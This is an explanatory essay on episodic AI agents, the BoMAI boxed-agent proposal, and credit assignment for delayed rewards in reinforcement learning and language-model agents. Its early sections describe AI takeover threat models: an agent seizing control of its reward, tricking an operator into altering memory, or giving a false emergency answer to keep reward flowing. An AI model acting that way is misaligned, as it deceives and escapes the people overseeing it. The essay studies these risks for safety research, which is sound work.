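# Tasks with delayed feedback that resist splitting into short episodes

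## Episodic agents and the work they may be unable to do

An episodic agent is an AI system that chooses its actions only to raise the reward it receives before a set cut-off. The interaction up to the cut-off is an episode, and the agent's reward for it is fixed once it ends. Some AI safety researchers favour such agents because a plan to seize power usually brings its rewards late, and an agent that gives no weight to late reward has no reason to begin one. However, the value of a research programme or a long investment often becomes clear only years later, so an agent that ignores everything beyond its cut-off might do such work badly, or at least worse than an agent that looks further ahead.

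### Reward, return and episodes

Episodic agents belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent takes an action, and its surroundings, called the environment, respond with a new situation and a number, called the reward. One example in the field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), is a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. It earns one point per can and loses three whenever its battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue it. Driving back to the charger earns nothing, but it can be the right move when the battery is low, because the agent aims to maximize its total reward over time, which Sutton and Barto call the return, rather than just the next reward.

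Their chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives two ways of adding it up. Some tasks have a natural end, like a game of chess, and there the return from step $t$ is a plain sum up to the final step $T$:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + R_{t+2} + \dots + R_T$$

Other tasks run on without limit, and a plain sum could grow to infinity. The usual remedy is discounting, which multiplies each later reward by another factor of a number $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

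$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

A reward fifty steps away counts for about 0.6 per cent of an immediate one when the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9, and about 61 per cent when $\gamma$ is 0.99. An agent with $\gamma = 0$ considers only the next reward, and Sutton and Barto call it "myopic".

AI safety researchers use "myopic" more loosely, for any agent that ignores reward after an early cutoff. This differs from discounting, which makes later reward count for less and less without reaching zero. An episodic agent can weigh every reward inside its episode equally and still give no weight to any reward after it ends. The optimisation horizon is the number of future steps of reward that a training or planning method takes into account. For an episodic agent, it is whatever remains of the episode.

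### Why a long horizon gives a reason to seize the reward

Textbook reinforcement learning assumes that reward is calculated outside the agent, which cannot alter the calculation at will. In practice the reward comes from a sensor, a program or a person at a keyboard, and a sufficiently capable agent might get control of any of them. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, argued that an agent able to take over the world and neutralise everyone who might stop it could then set its own reward to the maximum for the rest of its existence. They described this as "just the correct way for a reward maximizer to behave".

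Designing the reward more carefully does not obviously help. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) considers an idealised agent that must infer from its observations what the reward is for. Its designers send a high reward when something in the world satisfies them. The agent may conclude that sending the reward is itself what satisfied them, and no observation can refute this, because the satisfactory state and the high reward have always occurred together.

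How much this matters to an agent depends on its horizon. In a toy example, honest work earns 0.5 per step, while taking control of the reward requires 100 steps that earn nothing, after which the agent collects the maximum of 1 at every step. Over a horizon of $N$ steps, honest work yields $0.5N$ and the takeover yields $N - 100$, so the takeover is the better plan once $N$ exceeds 200. An agent with an episode of 150 steps has no reason to take over, because honest work yields 75 and the takeover yields 50. An agent that discounts over an unlimited future prefers the takeover whenever $\gamma^{100}$ is greater than 0.5, or $\gamma$ is above roughly 0.993.

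By the same calculation, a cleverer agent that needed only 20 steps to get control would gain from doing so in any episode longer than 40. A short horizon therefore removes the incentive only if the agent cannot gain from a takeover before the episode ends, and something other than the horizon has to guarantee that.

### Boxed Myopic AI

Cohen and colleagues proposed Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), an agent that runs on a computer in a sealed room with one human operator. At each step, the agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. The operator can press a button to open the door, but this first ends the episode and sets the reward for every remaining step to zero. This is meant to guarantee that nothing in the outside world can change the episode's rewards in response to the agent's actions, because the agent can influence that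 world only through the operator, who can leave only after the episode ends. For the room, they sketched a glass chamber inside two concrete shells, with near-vacuums between them, that would blow up if there were a leak.

Inside the room, the agent's objective in episode $i$ is the expected sum of the rewards from that episode's $m$ steps:

$$V = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_{(i,0)} + r_{(i,1)} + \dots + r_{(i,m-1)} \,\right]$$

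The sum of rewards that the agent tries to maximize in episode $i$ includes no reward from episode $i+1$. The agent keeps a very large collection of candidate world-models, each a complete hypothesis of how the operator's replies and rewards depend on what the agent prints. It uses Bayes' rule to weigh these models against everything that happened in previous episodes. At the start of an episode, it takes the most probable model and plans the behaviour that would earn the largest sum if that model were true.

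In some episodes a human mentor, a different person from the operator, chooses the actions instead of the agent, so that the agent can learn from the result. The mentor is more likely to take over an episode when the agent expects to learn more from it, and this probability falls towards zero as there is less left to learn.

The main result about the agent's ability is a theorem that compares its reward with the mentor's. Writing $V^{B}$ for the expected reward in an episode under BoMAI and $V^{h}$ for the expected reward if the mentor acted throughout, the theorem is that, with probability 1,

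$$\liminf_{i \to \infty} \left( V^{B} - V^{h} \right) \ge 0$$

For any margin, however small, BoMAI falls short of the mentor by more than that margin in only finitely many episodes. The proof shows that the agent's predictions become accurate for both its own behaviour and the mentor's. Since the agent always picks the plan that its model rates highest, it cannot then keep choosing something worse than what the mentor would have done. The proof assumes that the truth is among the candidate models, which requires so many candidates that nobody could run the algorithm. BoMAI's designers expected it to perform far better than the mentor, reasoning that no human learns everything they could from what they observe.

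The safety argument must also address the possibility that a clever agent might suspect its reward is whatever number the computer's memory holds, and trick the operator into having somebody alter that memory later. The design therefore penalises world-models that use a lot of memory during an episode. If models that include such outside schemes need more memory than the true model does, a severe enough penalty provably makes the agent very likely to end up planning without them.

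For delayed work, the problem is what counts as reward. The BoMAI paper suggests asking the agent to propose a promising research agenda, which a person must score because no program can. The operator has to score it inside the room, before anyone has run any of the experiments it proposes. The paper concedes that the agent has an incentive to give a convincing answer, and that "correctness is only selected for" as far as the operator can recognise it. Comparing the agent with the mentor doesn't solve this, since the same operator would score the mentor in the same room. If the mentor proposed an agenda that looked dull but would have cured a disease, it would earn little reward, and BoMAI would meet the theorem's standard by earning the same amount.

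When Michael Cohen posted the design online under the title *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Wei Dai, who writes on AI alignment, commented that the system seemed limited to questions whose answers the operator could correctly evaluate within one episode. Dai gave the example of a patient who lists some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. If the true answer is yes, the agent gets more reward by answering no, because after a yes the operator would leave and the reward would stop. Cohen accepted that the task has to be one that an operator "can convert into a reward without leaving". Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, thought the main drawback was competitive disadvantage, since anyone who relied on answers that merely look good would soon fall behind people with less restricted AI advisers.

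Cohen replied that the process could be repeated many times. An eminent cancer researcher would go in and ask for a proposal, test it outside and, if it failed, go back in, now harder to fool. As the judge improved, the proposals that looked plausible should increasingly be the correct ones. The operator could also use the next episode to ask for the best argument that the proposal will fail. Dai objected that this criticism would be just as optimised to sound good as the proposal was, so somebody would have to criticise the criticism, and so on through an exponentially growing tree of arguments. Repeated real-world testing seems the more promising of the two approaches, but it can go no faster than the tests themselves. A laboratory assay that takes a week allows fifty rounds a year, while a clinical programme that takes ten years allows perhaps three or four in a career.

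### What the agent remembers

Cohen's loop also lets the agent learn from outcomes that arrive after an episode ends. BoMAI's objective covers only the current episode, so it never acts to bring about later outcomes, but it keeps its memory of past episodes. When the researcher returns and reports that last month's compound did nothing, that fact enters the record, and every later world-model has to account for it. Over enough episodes, the agent can learn accurately which proposals work in the outside world, including effects that take years to appear, provided somebody eventually reports them.

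Knowing that an agenda will succeed affects the agent's choice only if the operator's reward depends on whether it will succeed, for instance because the operator has learned to tell good agendas from bad. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) described a variant that ties reward more closely to outcomes. Each episode ends with a description of some possible event, and the operator enters a probability that it will happen. The agent also sees a record of how the events from earlier episodes turned out. It earns the logarithm of the operator's probability if the event happens, and the logarithm of one minus that probability if it does not.

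If the agent's model gives an event an 80 per cent probability, the agent's expected score is −0.69 when the operator's belief stays at 50 per cent and −0.50, the maximum, when the agent has moved that belief to 80 per cent. So the agent does best by making the operator's belief match its own forecast. It has no reason to rig the result, because it predicts the log as a sequence that its actions cannot influence.

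In this variant, a late outcome affects what counts as success but does not become a goal for the agent. The variant is as theoretical as the original, and it rewards better forecasts, which may or may not be what the operator wants. In the online discussion, Cohen imagined asking an earlier version, which drew prediction tasks at random, about curing cancer. It told the operator to study economics instead, because the operator had larger gaps in knowledge there.

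Even with memory, an agent that counts only today's reward will not try an unpromising approach for the sake of what it will teach next month. In BoMAI, the mentor's episodes provide this exploration. The BoMAI paper notes that dismissing the mentor once people are satisfied with the agent gives up any guarantee of further improvement.

### Length, delay and interdependence

Discussions of "long-horizon" tasks tend to run together three properties that cause an episodic agent different amounts of trouble.

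Task length is the amount of work a task takes, usually counted in hours of skilled human time. A thousand-page mathematical proof is a very long task, but if it is written in a language that a computer can check, it can be verified as soon as it is finished. An episodic agent therefore needs only an episode long enough to complete the proof. Dai suggested this approach for BoMAI, with very long episodes and several people in the room to evaluate the answer. For an agent without a sealed room, however, each extension of the episode restores some of the incentive in the toy calculation.

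Feedback delay is the time between finishing an action and learning how good it was. Planting a tree takes half an hour, but it may take twenty years to find out whether it was the right tree in the right place. Stretching the episode to twenty years would defeat the episode's purpose. BoMAI's room makes the condition stricter, because even a result that appears outside after five minutes is too late unless the test can happen inside. Cohen pointed out that some tests can happen inside, since a machine could synthesise a protein that the agent describes, measure what it does and set the reward without an operator.

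The parts of a task are interdependent when the value of each depends on the others. This can be true even of a short task with immediate feedback. Someone composing a crossword can fill the grid in an hour and see at once whether it works, but no entry can be judged alone, because a good word across can make every word down impossible. Rewarding entries one at a time would therefore teach an agent to choose good words even when they don't fit together. Sutton and Barto give the same warning about chess, where an agent rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture them even when doing so loses the game.

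Evidence that an AI system can handle one of the three properties may reveal little about whether it can handle the others. For example, a system that completes a week of programming with an automatic test at the end has shown that it can handle long tasks, but this is very little evidence that it can handle delayed feedback. People probably treat the three properties as one because a research programme usually has all of them.

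### An episodic objective and short training episodes

BoMAI is episodic by construction because its designers wrote the sum over $m$ steps directly into its planner. Developers do not write an objective into a neural network this way. Training makes rewarded behaviour more likely, but the objective the network ends up pursuing, if it pursues one, may differ from the one in the training set-up. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a well-known case in which researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right whether or not the coin was there.

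A network trained on one-hour episodes may acquire aims that extend beyond the hour. The online essay *Open Problems with Myopia* distinguishes myopic training from myopic cognition and proposes a test for myopic cognition. Pressing a button earns +1 in the current episode and −10 in the next. An agent that counts only the current episode presses it, while one that looks ahead does not. But the test can mislead if the agent reasons that its predecessor thinks exactly as it does. Pressing then goes with a predecessor who also pressed, for a total of −9 in the current episode, while refraining goes with a total of 0. A strictly episodic agent might therefore refrain.

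A network trained on short episodes may have abilities from elsewhere, such as from earlier training on text, that help it with long projects. Its performance on those projects is evidence of how much skill a network has after short training, but weaker evidence of how an agent with that skill would perform if it gave no weight to late results.

### The argument in four premises

The case against episodic agents can now be put in a form that allows each part to be tested.

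1. The value of some important work shows only after the episode has ended.
2. An agent that receives no reward for late results does not become good at producing them.
3. No judgement made within the episode predicts the late value well enough.
4. The work does not split into parts that somebody can judge separately, each in time.

If all four hold, episodic agents do this work worse than agents with long horizons.

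Few people would dispute that some value appears only after an episode ends, though how much depends on how long an episode can safely be. The claim about learning is less settled than it looks, because BoMAI could in principle learn a lot about late outcomes from its own records.

The case of the operator in the sealed room shows how early judgement would fail, and *Open Problems with Myopia* adds a dilemma. An overseer who sees everything the agent produces may be deceived by it, while one who sees less is a poorer judge of the consequences. If that overseer rejects whatever is unclear, the agent can do only things with immediate and easily explained benefits. The training method in *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) is based on the opposite hope, that an overseer's forecast of usefulness can replace the outcome. Research on factored cognition challenges the claim that the work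 cannot be split. It tests whether many workers who each see a small part of a hard problem can solve it together.

Good enough early judgements or a good enough division of the work would each defeat the argument on their own. The conclusion also compares episodic agents with agents that have longer horizons, but the four premises describe only the episodic ones. An agent with a ten-year horizon has an objective that covers the late result, but if it receives only a single number at the end, it still has to learn from that number which of its thousands of actions were worth taking.

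## What a learner can get from rewards that arrive late

Credit assignment means working out which earlier actions caused a later result. When a single reward follows a thousand actions, a training method can separate their effects only by comparing many episodes in which the agent acted differently.

### Two ways to pass a late reward back

Suppose an episode has ten steps and the whole reward arrives at the end. On the first step the agent chooses A or B, and choosing A adds 1 to the final reward. The agent's later actions don't affect the reward, but each step randomly raises or lowers it by 1.

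In Monte Carlo learning, the agent waits until the episode ends and credits the whole return to every action in it. It tries A many times and B many times, then compares the average returns. These averages are unbiased, meaning they are not systematically too high or too low, but each single return is noisy. Here chance gives the return a standard deviation of about 3.2, three times the effect of the choice, so the agent needs about 157 episodes of each option to detect that effect reliably. With fifty steps instead of ten, it would need about 785 of each, because five times as many chance events affect each return.

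Temporal-difference learning does not wait for the end. It keeps an estimate $V(s)$ of the return still to come from each situation $s$. After every step it moves the estimate for the situation the agent has just left part of the way towards the reward it received plus the estimate for the situation it has reached:

$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\left[R_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\right]$$

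The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far each update moves the estimate. An update target that uses the value estimate $V(s_{t+1})$ is less noisy than a Monte Carlo return, because $V(s_{t+1})$ draws on many earlier episodes, while the return depends on chance events in just one.

The drawback is that a late reward takes many episodes to affect the estimates for early steps. Suppose the example has no chance events, the agent always chooses A, $\alpha$ is 0.1, $\gamma$ is 1 and every estimate starts at zero. The first episode raises only the estimate for the last step, to 0.1. The second raises that estimate to 0.19 and the one for the step before it to 0.01. The estimate for the first step stays at zero until the tenth episode, when it rises to one ten-billionth. It reaches about 0.02 after 50 episodes and 0.55 after 100, while the true value is 1. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 would let the reward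 affect the first step's estimate within ten episodes, but each estimate would then be only as reliable as the latest sample.

Many practical methods blend the two, passing some of the news back several steps at once in return for some extra noise.

### Moving the reward to the step that earned it

Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, tried to remove the delay from the learner's point of view. They trained a neural network to read an episode from the beginning and predict its final return after every step. The reward for a step is then the change in the prediction:

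$$\tilde{r}_t = \hat{G}_t - \hat{G}_{t-1}$$

When an action makes a good ending more likely, the predicted return rises, and the agent immediately receives that increase as its reward. These changes add up to the final prediction, and a correction at the end makes up any difference from the true return. Each episode therefore keeps its total reward, so the best behaviour stays the same. If the predictions were perfect, the learner would only have to average the reward at each step and could ignore everything that came later.

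In the ten-step example, a perfect predictor with access to the chance events would change its forecast when the agent chose and again at each later chance event. Nine of the ten chance events would then no longer obscure the effect of the choice, so about 16 episodes of each option would be enough.

One of the paper's test tasks has much the same structure. The first action determines whether the agent gets a bonus, random events follow, and the whole reward comes at the end. The table gives the number of episodes each method took to learn the right first action, averaged over 100 runs.

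| Method | Delay of 10 steps | 20 steps | 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| RUDDER | 3,520 | 3,814 | 3,667 |
| Monte Carlo | 10,921 | 22,911 | 41,922 |
| Temporal difference (Q-learning) | 66,141 | 171,572 | 305,894 |

Arjona-Medina and colleagues described RUDDER's advantage as exponential in the delay, but these figures suggest slower growth. Lengthening the delay by ten steps multiplied the temporal-difference figure by 2.6, and the next ten steps multiplied it by 1.8, whereas exponential growth would have kept the factor constant. RUDDER's own figure hardly changed. The gains were smaller on 52 Atari games, where adding RUDDER to a standard method gave a higher final score in 29 games and a lower one in 23. The researchers also warn that the network has trouble with very long sequences and can assign spurious rewards.

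*Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (Selvakumar, 2026) compares RUDDER with a newer method that first tests statistically which features of a situation the agent's actions control, then gives credit only to the decisions that changed those features. On a watch-repair task where one decision determines a payment 50 steps later, RUDDER took 3,327 episodes on average and the newer method took 1,532. Even the newer method needed more than a thousand finished episodes to learn a single yes-or-no decision.

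RUDDER's network also learns only from finished episodes. Redistributing the reward reduces the number of late results a learner needs, but it cannot make the first one arrive sooner.

### How language-model agents learn from one score

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. When it works as an agent, in each turn it writes some reasoning and a command, such as a web search, and a program runs the command and returns the output. Developers often train such agents only on whether the final result was right.

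A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt $i$ gets a score $R_i$. The method then computes how far each score lies above or below the group's average $\mu$, in units of the group's standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

If two of eight attempts succeed, GRPO assigns +1.73 to each success and −0.58 to each failure. It applies that number to every token of the attempt, making all the tokens of a success more likely and all the tokens of a failure less likely.

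Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, finds that giving every step the same credit or blame works reasonably well when the model writes a single answer of a few thousand tokens. Agents' attempts are much longer, averaging about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens in one set-up where agents repaired real software. If such an attempt fails, a wrong command on the third turn gets the same penalty as dozens of correct ones after it. Zhang cites experiments in which agents trained this way failed to learn tasks with many turns or began repeating themselves. The survey also puts the signal-to-noise ratio at roughly 100 times worse over 100 turns than over one, but that figure deserves little weight because a later section denies that length alone determines how much worse the ratio gets.

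*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) reaches a similar view from a much larger collection of 1,547 papers on agents with long tasks. It finds that outcome-only signals become less informative as tasks get longer, and that researchers have responded by creating signals for single steps. But it also cites a result that GRPO already does some step-level credit assignment as a side effect of comparing attempts within a group. The eight attempts above show how this could happen. If all eight begin with the same search, that search gets +1.73 twice and −0.58 six times, which adds up to zero. Only the steps that differ between successes and failures keep any credit. So one score per attempt does carry information about single steps, but extracting it takes many attempts.

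People can supply the missing detail by marking each step, but this is expensive. Chen and colleagues describe a project on mathematics problems in which marking each step worked clearly better than marking only the final answer, but required 800,000 human labels. Much of the work in 2026 has therefore tried to assign credit to each step using the outcome, once the attempt is over.

In *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) show the model the successful outcome of its attempt and measure the probability it now assigns to each action it took. Actions more probable than the attempt's average get extra credit, and less probable ones get less. They add this credit to the GRPO score, and the extra calculation takes about 8 per cent of training time. With a model of 7 billion parameters, success on simulated household chores rose from 77.6 per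 cent under GRPO to 91.4 per cent, and success in a simulated web shop rose from 66.1 to 73.8 per cent. The GRPO figures come from an earlier paper, as do those for GiGPO, another step-level method, which had already reached 90.8 and 72.8 per cent. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from step-level credit in general, and little from hindsight in particular.

In *Self-Credit*, Yin, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained agents to answer hard questions by searching through documents. When an agent's record of its work grows too long, it writes a summary and cites the earlier turns that held the important evidence. A turn gets the most extra credit if at least two successful attempts cite it and no failed ones do. It gets a heavier penalty if at least two failed attempts cite it and no successful ones do. If both successful and failed attempts cite it, it gets no adjustment. This comparison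 guards against an agent citing everything to collect credit. On one set of 83 questions, the method beat the strongest alternatives by 8.5 percentage points (about seven questions) with a smaller model and 5.6 with a larger one.

*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides the cleanest comparison. It reports results for the same small model trained on the household chores, with only the mixture of whole-attempt and step-level credit varied. Whole-attempt credit alone gave 85.9 per cent success, step-level credit alone gave 84.6, and the best fixed mixture gave 93.1. A mixture that leaned further towards step-level credit where the model's response had been more surprising gave 96.9, but randomly shuffling the same weights among the steps reduced this to 88.5. Step-level credit is apparently noisy too, since it rests on comparisons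 among fewer examples. Some of these gaps may also be luck, because the headline result comes from a single training run.

"Long-horizon" in these titles refers to the number of steps, not to feedback delay. The household chores are capped at 50 steps and the shopping tasks at 15, and all the tasks run on a computer that can score each attempt as soon as it ends. When results take years, the main problem is that there are so few of them.

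### How many late results a learner needs

Suppose a project succeeds half the time, and one choice early on would raise that to 51 per cent. The usual standard for detecting such a difference allows a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when there is no difference and an 80 per cent chance of finding the difference when it is real. The number of trials needed for each option is then approximately

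$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,\right]}{(p_2-p_1)^2} = \frac{7.85 \times 0.4999}{0.01^2} \approx 39{,}000$$

or about 78,000 for the two options together.

If a trial is a one-minute simulation, a single computer finishes all the trials in under eight weeks, and a thousand computers finish in less than an hour and a half. If a trial takes a week of real time, running the trials one after another takes 1,500 years, and running a thousand at a time takes 18 months. If a trial takes three years, even running a thousand at a time takes about 235 years.

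Improvements larger than one point need far fewer trials. Detecting a rise from 50 to 60 per cent takes fewer than 400 trials per option, and detecting a rise from 50 to 75 per cent takes fewer than 60. A learner also does not have to wait for statistical significance. It can favour whichever option is ahead, and a mistake about a one-point difference does little harm. The same trials can test many choices at once, provided the learner varies each choice independently of the others. But these advantages have to offset much longer trials. Looking for a ten-point effect instead of a one-point effect cuts the number of trials by a factor of 100, whereas increasing the delay from a minute to three years makes each trial 1.6 million times longer.

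This calculation doesn't depend on the number of steps in a trial, so a trial of ten thousand steps counts for as much as a trial of ten. Wang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?*, proved a far more general result along these lines. For problems with a finite number of situations and actions, where the total reward of an episode is capped at 1 regardless of its length, they gave an algorithm that finds a nearly optimal policy. The number of episodes it needs grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of steps per episode. Going from 100 steps to 10,000 doubles that logarithm.

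The cap on the total reward is essential. In the ten-step example, each extra step could add or subtract 1, so longer episodes had noisier returns. When the total has to lie between 0 and 1, the return is at most as noisy as a fair coin toss, regardless of the episode's length. Many real projects resemble this second case. For example, a drug is either approved or not, however many steps its development took.

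The result has some limits. According to the NeurIPS meta-review of *Is Long Horizon RL More Difficult Than Short Horizon RL?* (2020), expert reviewers welcomed it but thought that the paper "might be overstating its contributions a bit". The original algorithm was extremely slow to run and needed far more episodes as the number of situations and actions grew. Zhang, Ji and Du (2020), in *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?*, made it exponentially faster and reduced that dependence, but a method that lists every situation still suits small problems best, and a research programme almost never meets exactly the same situation twice. The theorem also counts episodes rather than time, so it doesn't help somebody who has to wait three years for each one.

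Together, the theory and the experiments suggest that researchers are making good progress on the technical problem of learning when many steps separate an action from its reward. This progress does not solve the separate problem of rewards that take years to arrive.

### Simulated delay and calendar delay

In a simulator, each step is a calculation, so a faster chip shortens every delay and more chips allow more episodes at once. More computing power doesn't shorten the wait to see how a tree grows or whether a patient survives for five years. *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists health care and robotic manipulation among the applications ruled out by the need to collect long-horizon data.

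Slow trials can run in parallel if there is money for it, but this helps less than it seems to. If a grower plants a thousand trees this spring, all the results will arrive in twenty years, too late to improve the choice of any of those trees. Trial and error still takes successive rounds, and by the last round, the conditions that made the first results informative may have changed.

A simulator also allows replay. Zhang describes methods that return to a point in the middle of a model's solution, have the model continue from there several times, and score how promising that point was by the share of correct answers. Zhang proves that if an experimenter can restore the exact state before an action, try a different action and let everything else run by the same rules, the average difference in outcome is an unbiased measure of what the action contributed. Replay isn't possible with a real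 company, because nobody can restore it to its state before it hired its chief engineer.

Without replay, even a complete written record may not show whether an action helped or harmed. Zhang proves this with an abstract example, which a business case can illustrate. A consultant advises half of her clients to cut their prices, choosing them on an impression she never records, and every client prospers. Cutting prices is good advice on average if the clients who cut would otherwise have failed and the rest would have prospered either way. It is bad advice if the clients who cut would have prospered anyway and a cut would have ruined the rest. The files would be identical in both cases, so no amount of further data of the same kind would distinguish them.

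People can sometimes build a model of a slow process so that the delay passes in simulated time rather than real time. The learner can then run as many trials as it needs, but it learns what works in the model, and checking the model against reality still requires real results, which are scarce and arrive late.

### Where the episodic restriction should cost most

This scarcity applies to every learner. An agent with a ten-year horizon gives weight to results ten years away, but it gets no more of them, and no sooner, than an episodic agent would. The table shows the smallest improvement on a 50 per cent success rate that ten years of trials could detect, by the same statistical standard as before, with the trials split equally between the two options.

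| Delay before the result | 10 trials at a time | 1,000 trials at a time |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 1.5 points | 0.15 points |
| One month | 8 points | 0.8 points |
| One year | 26 points | 2.8 points |
| Three years | about 41 points | 5 points |

An agent running ten three-year projects at a time could learn from its rewards only which choices all but decided a project's outcome. It would miss nearly everything that separates a good strategy from a fairly good one.

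This suggests that an episodic restriction limits learning most when results take longer than a safe episode to arrive but come soon enough for thousands of trials. If an episode lasts a day, that might mean results that take between a few days and a few months. When the result arrives within the episode, the restriction has no effect on learning, because the agent's reward already includes the result. When the result takes many years, agents get too few results to learn much from them, with or without the restriction.

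No one appears to have tested this inference directly. A good test would train episodic and long-horizon agents on the same task, varying only the calendar delay, to find where the gap between them is widest. Some existing work is relevant to parts of the inference.

*What makes math problems hard for reinforcement learning*, a 2024 case study, describes a program trained to find sequences of moves that solve algebra problems. Each episode ended after 200 or 400 moves, and the program could not solve any problem that needed more moves than the cap. This fits the idea that the harm to learning rises steeply once the result falls outside the episode. Setting the cap too high, however, could slow training considerably. The study bears on only one side of the supposed peak, because it used short delays in a simulator and gave no reward for unfinished solutions.

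Recommender systems, which choose the videos or products that a website shows each user, are probably the nearest real case of a moderate delay. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) notes that developers can divide a user's history into short sessions but usually want to influence behaviour over a long period. If users change slowly, the effect of one recommendation is hard to learn, although the paper considers the problem solvable. A large platform with millions of users has millions of month-long trials under way at any time. A system that counts only the current session misses long-term effects that a long-horizon system would have enough data to learn.

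There is good reason to expect a lower peak than this suggests, because people who run an episodic agent can also use the thousands of finished trials that would teach a long-horizon one. They can find early measurements in those trials that predict the late result, and reward the agent for those measurements within the episode. RUDDER's network does something similar when it forecasts the return from the steps so far. The restriction would then cause the largest loss where the data for working around it are also most plentiful, and the remaining loss would depend on how well the early measurement still predicted the late result once an agent was trying to raise it.

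At the longest delays, however, an episodic agent's disadvantage may not shrink as close to zero as the inference implies. The inference concerns learning from late rewards, but an agent can also pursue a late result with knowledge it acquired elsewhere. A model that has learned a lot of pharmacology may choose sensible experiments for a drug whose trials will take ten years, even if it has never received a reward for such a drug. A long-horizon agent would use that knowledge to help the drug eventually succeed, whereas an episodic agent would use it only as far as somebody rewarded it for doing so within the episode, for instance because an overseer expected the experiment to prove useful. How much this matters depends on how much skill an agent can transfer from tasks with quick feedback to slow work.

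## Whether skill learned on short tasks carries over to long ones

The argument against episodic agents assumes that an agent not rewarded for late results does not become good at producing them. Language models are the most obvious counterexample. Feedback in their basic training is about as quick as possible, yet they can write a long, coherent report or work on a program for hours.

### Learning long work one word at a time

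In the first and largest stage of training, a language model predicts each next word in a huge collection of text. After every prediction, the training method compares the model's probabilities with the actual next word and adjusts the network slightly, without scoring any chapter as a whole.

The model becomes coherent because coherence helps it predict. For example, the laboratory diary of a ten-year drug programme might show the team dropping a compound in year six because of a toxicity result from year two. A model that has kept track of that result will predict the decision better than one that has not. Each prediction gets immediate feedback, but the information that improves the prediction can be hundreds of pages back.

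The text also records feedback that people waited a long time to get. A forestry manual summarizes the results of plantings that took generations to mature, and a model that learns to predict the manual picks up some of that knowledge without waiting for trees to grow. An agent can therefore become good at producing late results by imitating people who were good at it, even if it never receives a reward for one, so the premise is false as a general claim.

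Imitation is limited by what archives contain, though, and they leave out many failed projects and much of the informal judgement behind the successful ones. A model might combine the knowledge of many experts and outperform each of them, but the records will not show which of two untried strategies works better after ten years.

### Effective horizon length

In 2020 it was reasonable to expect that long tasks would need long training. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, built this possibility into a widely read draft report on when AI might transform the world. Cotra defined a training problem's effective horizon length as the amount of experience a model must process before anyone can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. The unit was the subjective second, meaning as much experience as a person has in one second. In simplified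 form, the computation needed for training is

$$C = F \times H \times N$$

where $F$ is the computation the model uses per subjective second, $H$ is the effective horizon length and $N$ is the number of samples it needs, which grows with the size of the model.

For next-word prediction, the effective horizon $H$ is about one second. If it took an hour of work to tell whether a change to the model had helped, training would take 3,600 times as much computation, and if it took a year, about 32 million times as much. Cotra spread probability over short, medium and long horizons. A long task can still have a short effective horizon if useful feedback arrives along the way. Because $H$ measures experience rather than calendar time, the formula accounts for the computation needed for a simulated year but not the time spent waiting for a real one.

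### METR's time horizons

The best-known measurements of what has happened since come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its time horizon is a measure of task length, and has nothing to do with how far ahead an agent looks for reward. METR describes the method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays professionals, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, to do each task as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts the same task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

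$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a human takes to do the task, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50 per cent time horizon, $h$, is the task length at which the curve puts the agent's chance of success at one half. The agent usually finishes several times faster than a person.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used 228 tasks, 31 of them at least eight hours long, and found that AI models' time horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019. METR's November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), put the recent doubling time at about 3.6 months, a tenfold increase every year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

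This progress was faster than Cotra expected, even though the trend was already visible. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Cotra recalled forecasting a median of 24 hours for the end of 2026. The best measured model at the time of the forecast managed about five hours. A month later, METR estimated about 12 hours for that model's successor.

Under Cotra's formula, if every training sample had to last 27 hours, training would take about 97,000 times as much compute as next-word training. Developers have trained models that can do day-long tasks with nowhere near that much compute, so the effective horizon must have been far shorter than the tasks.

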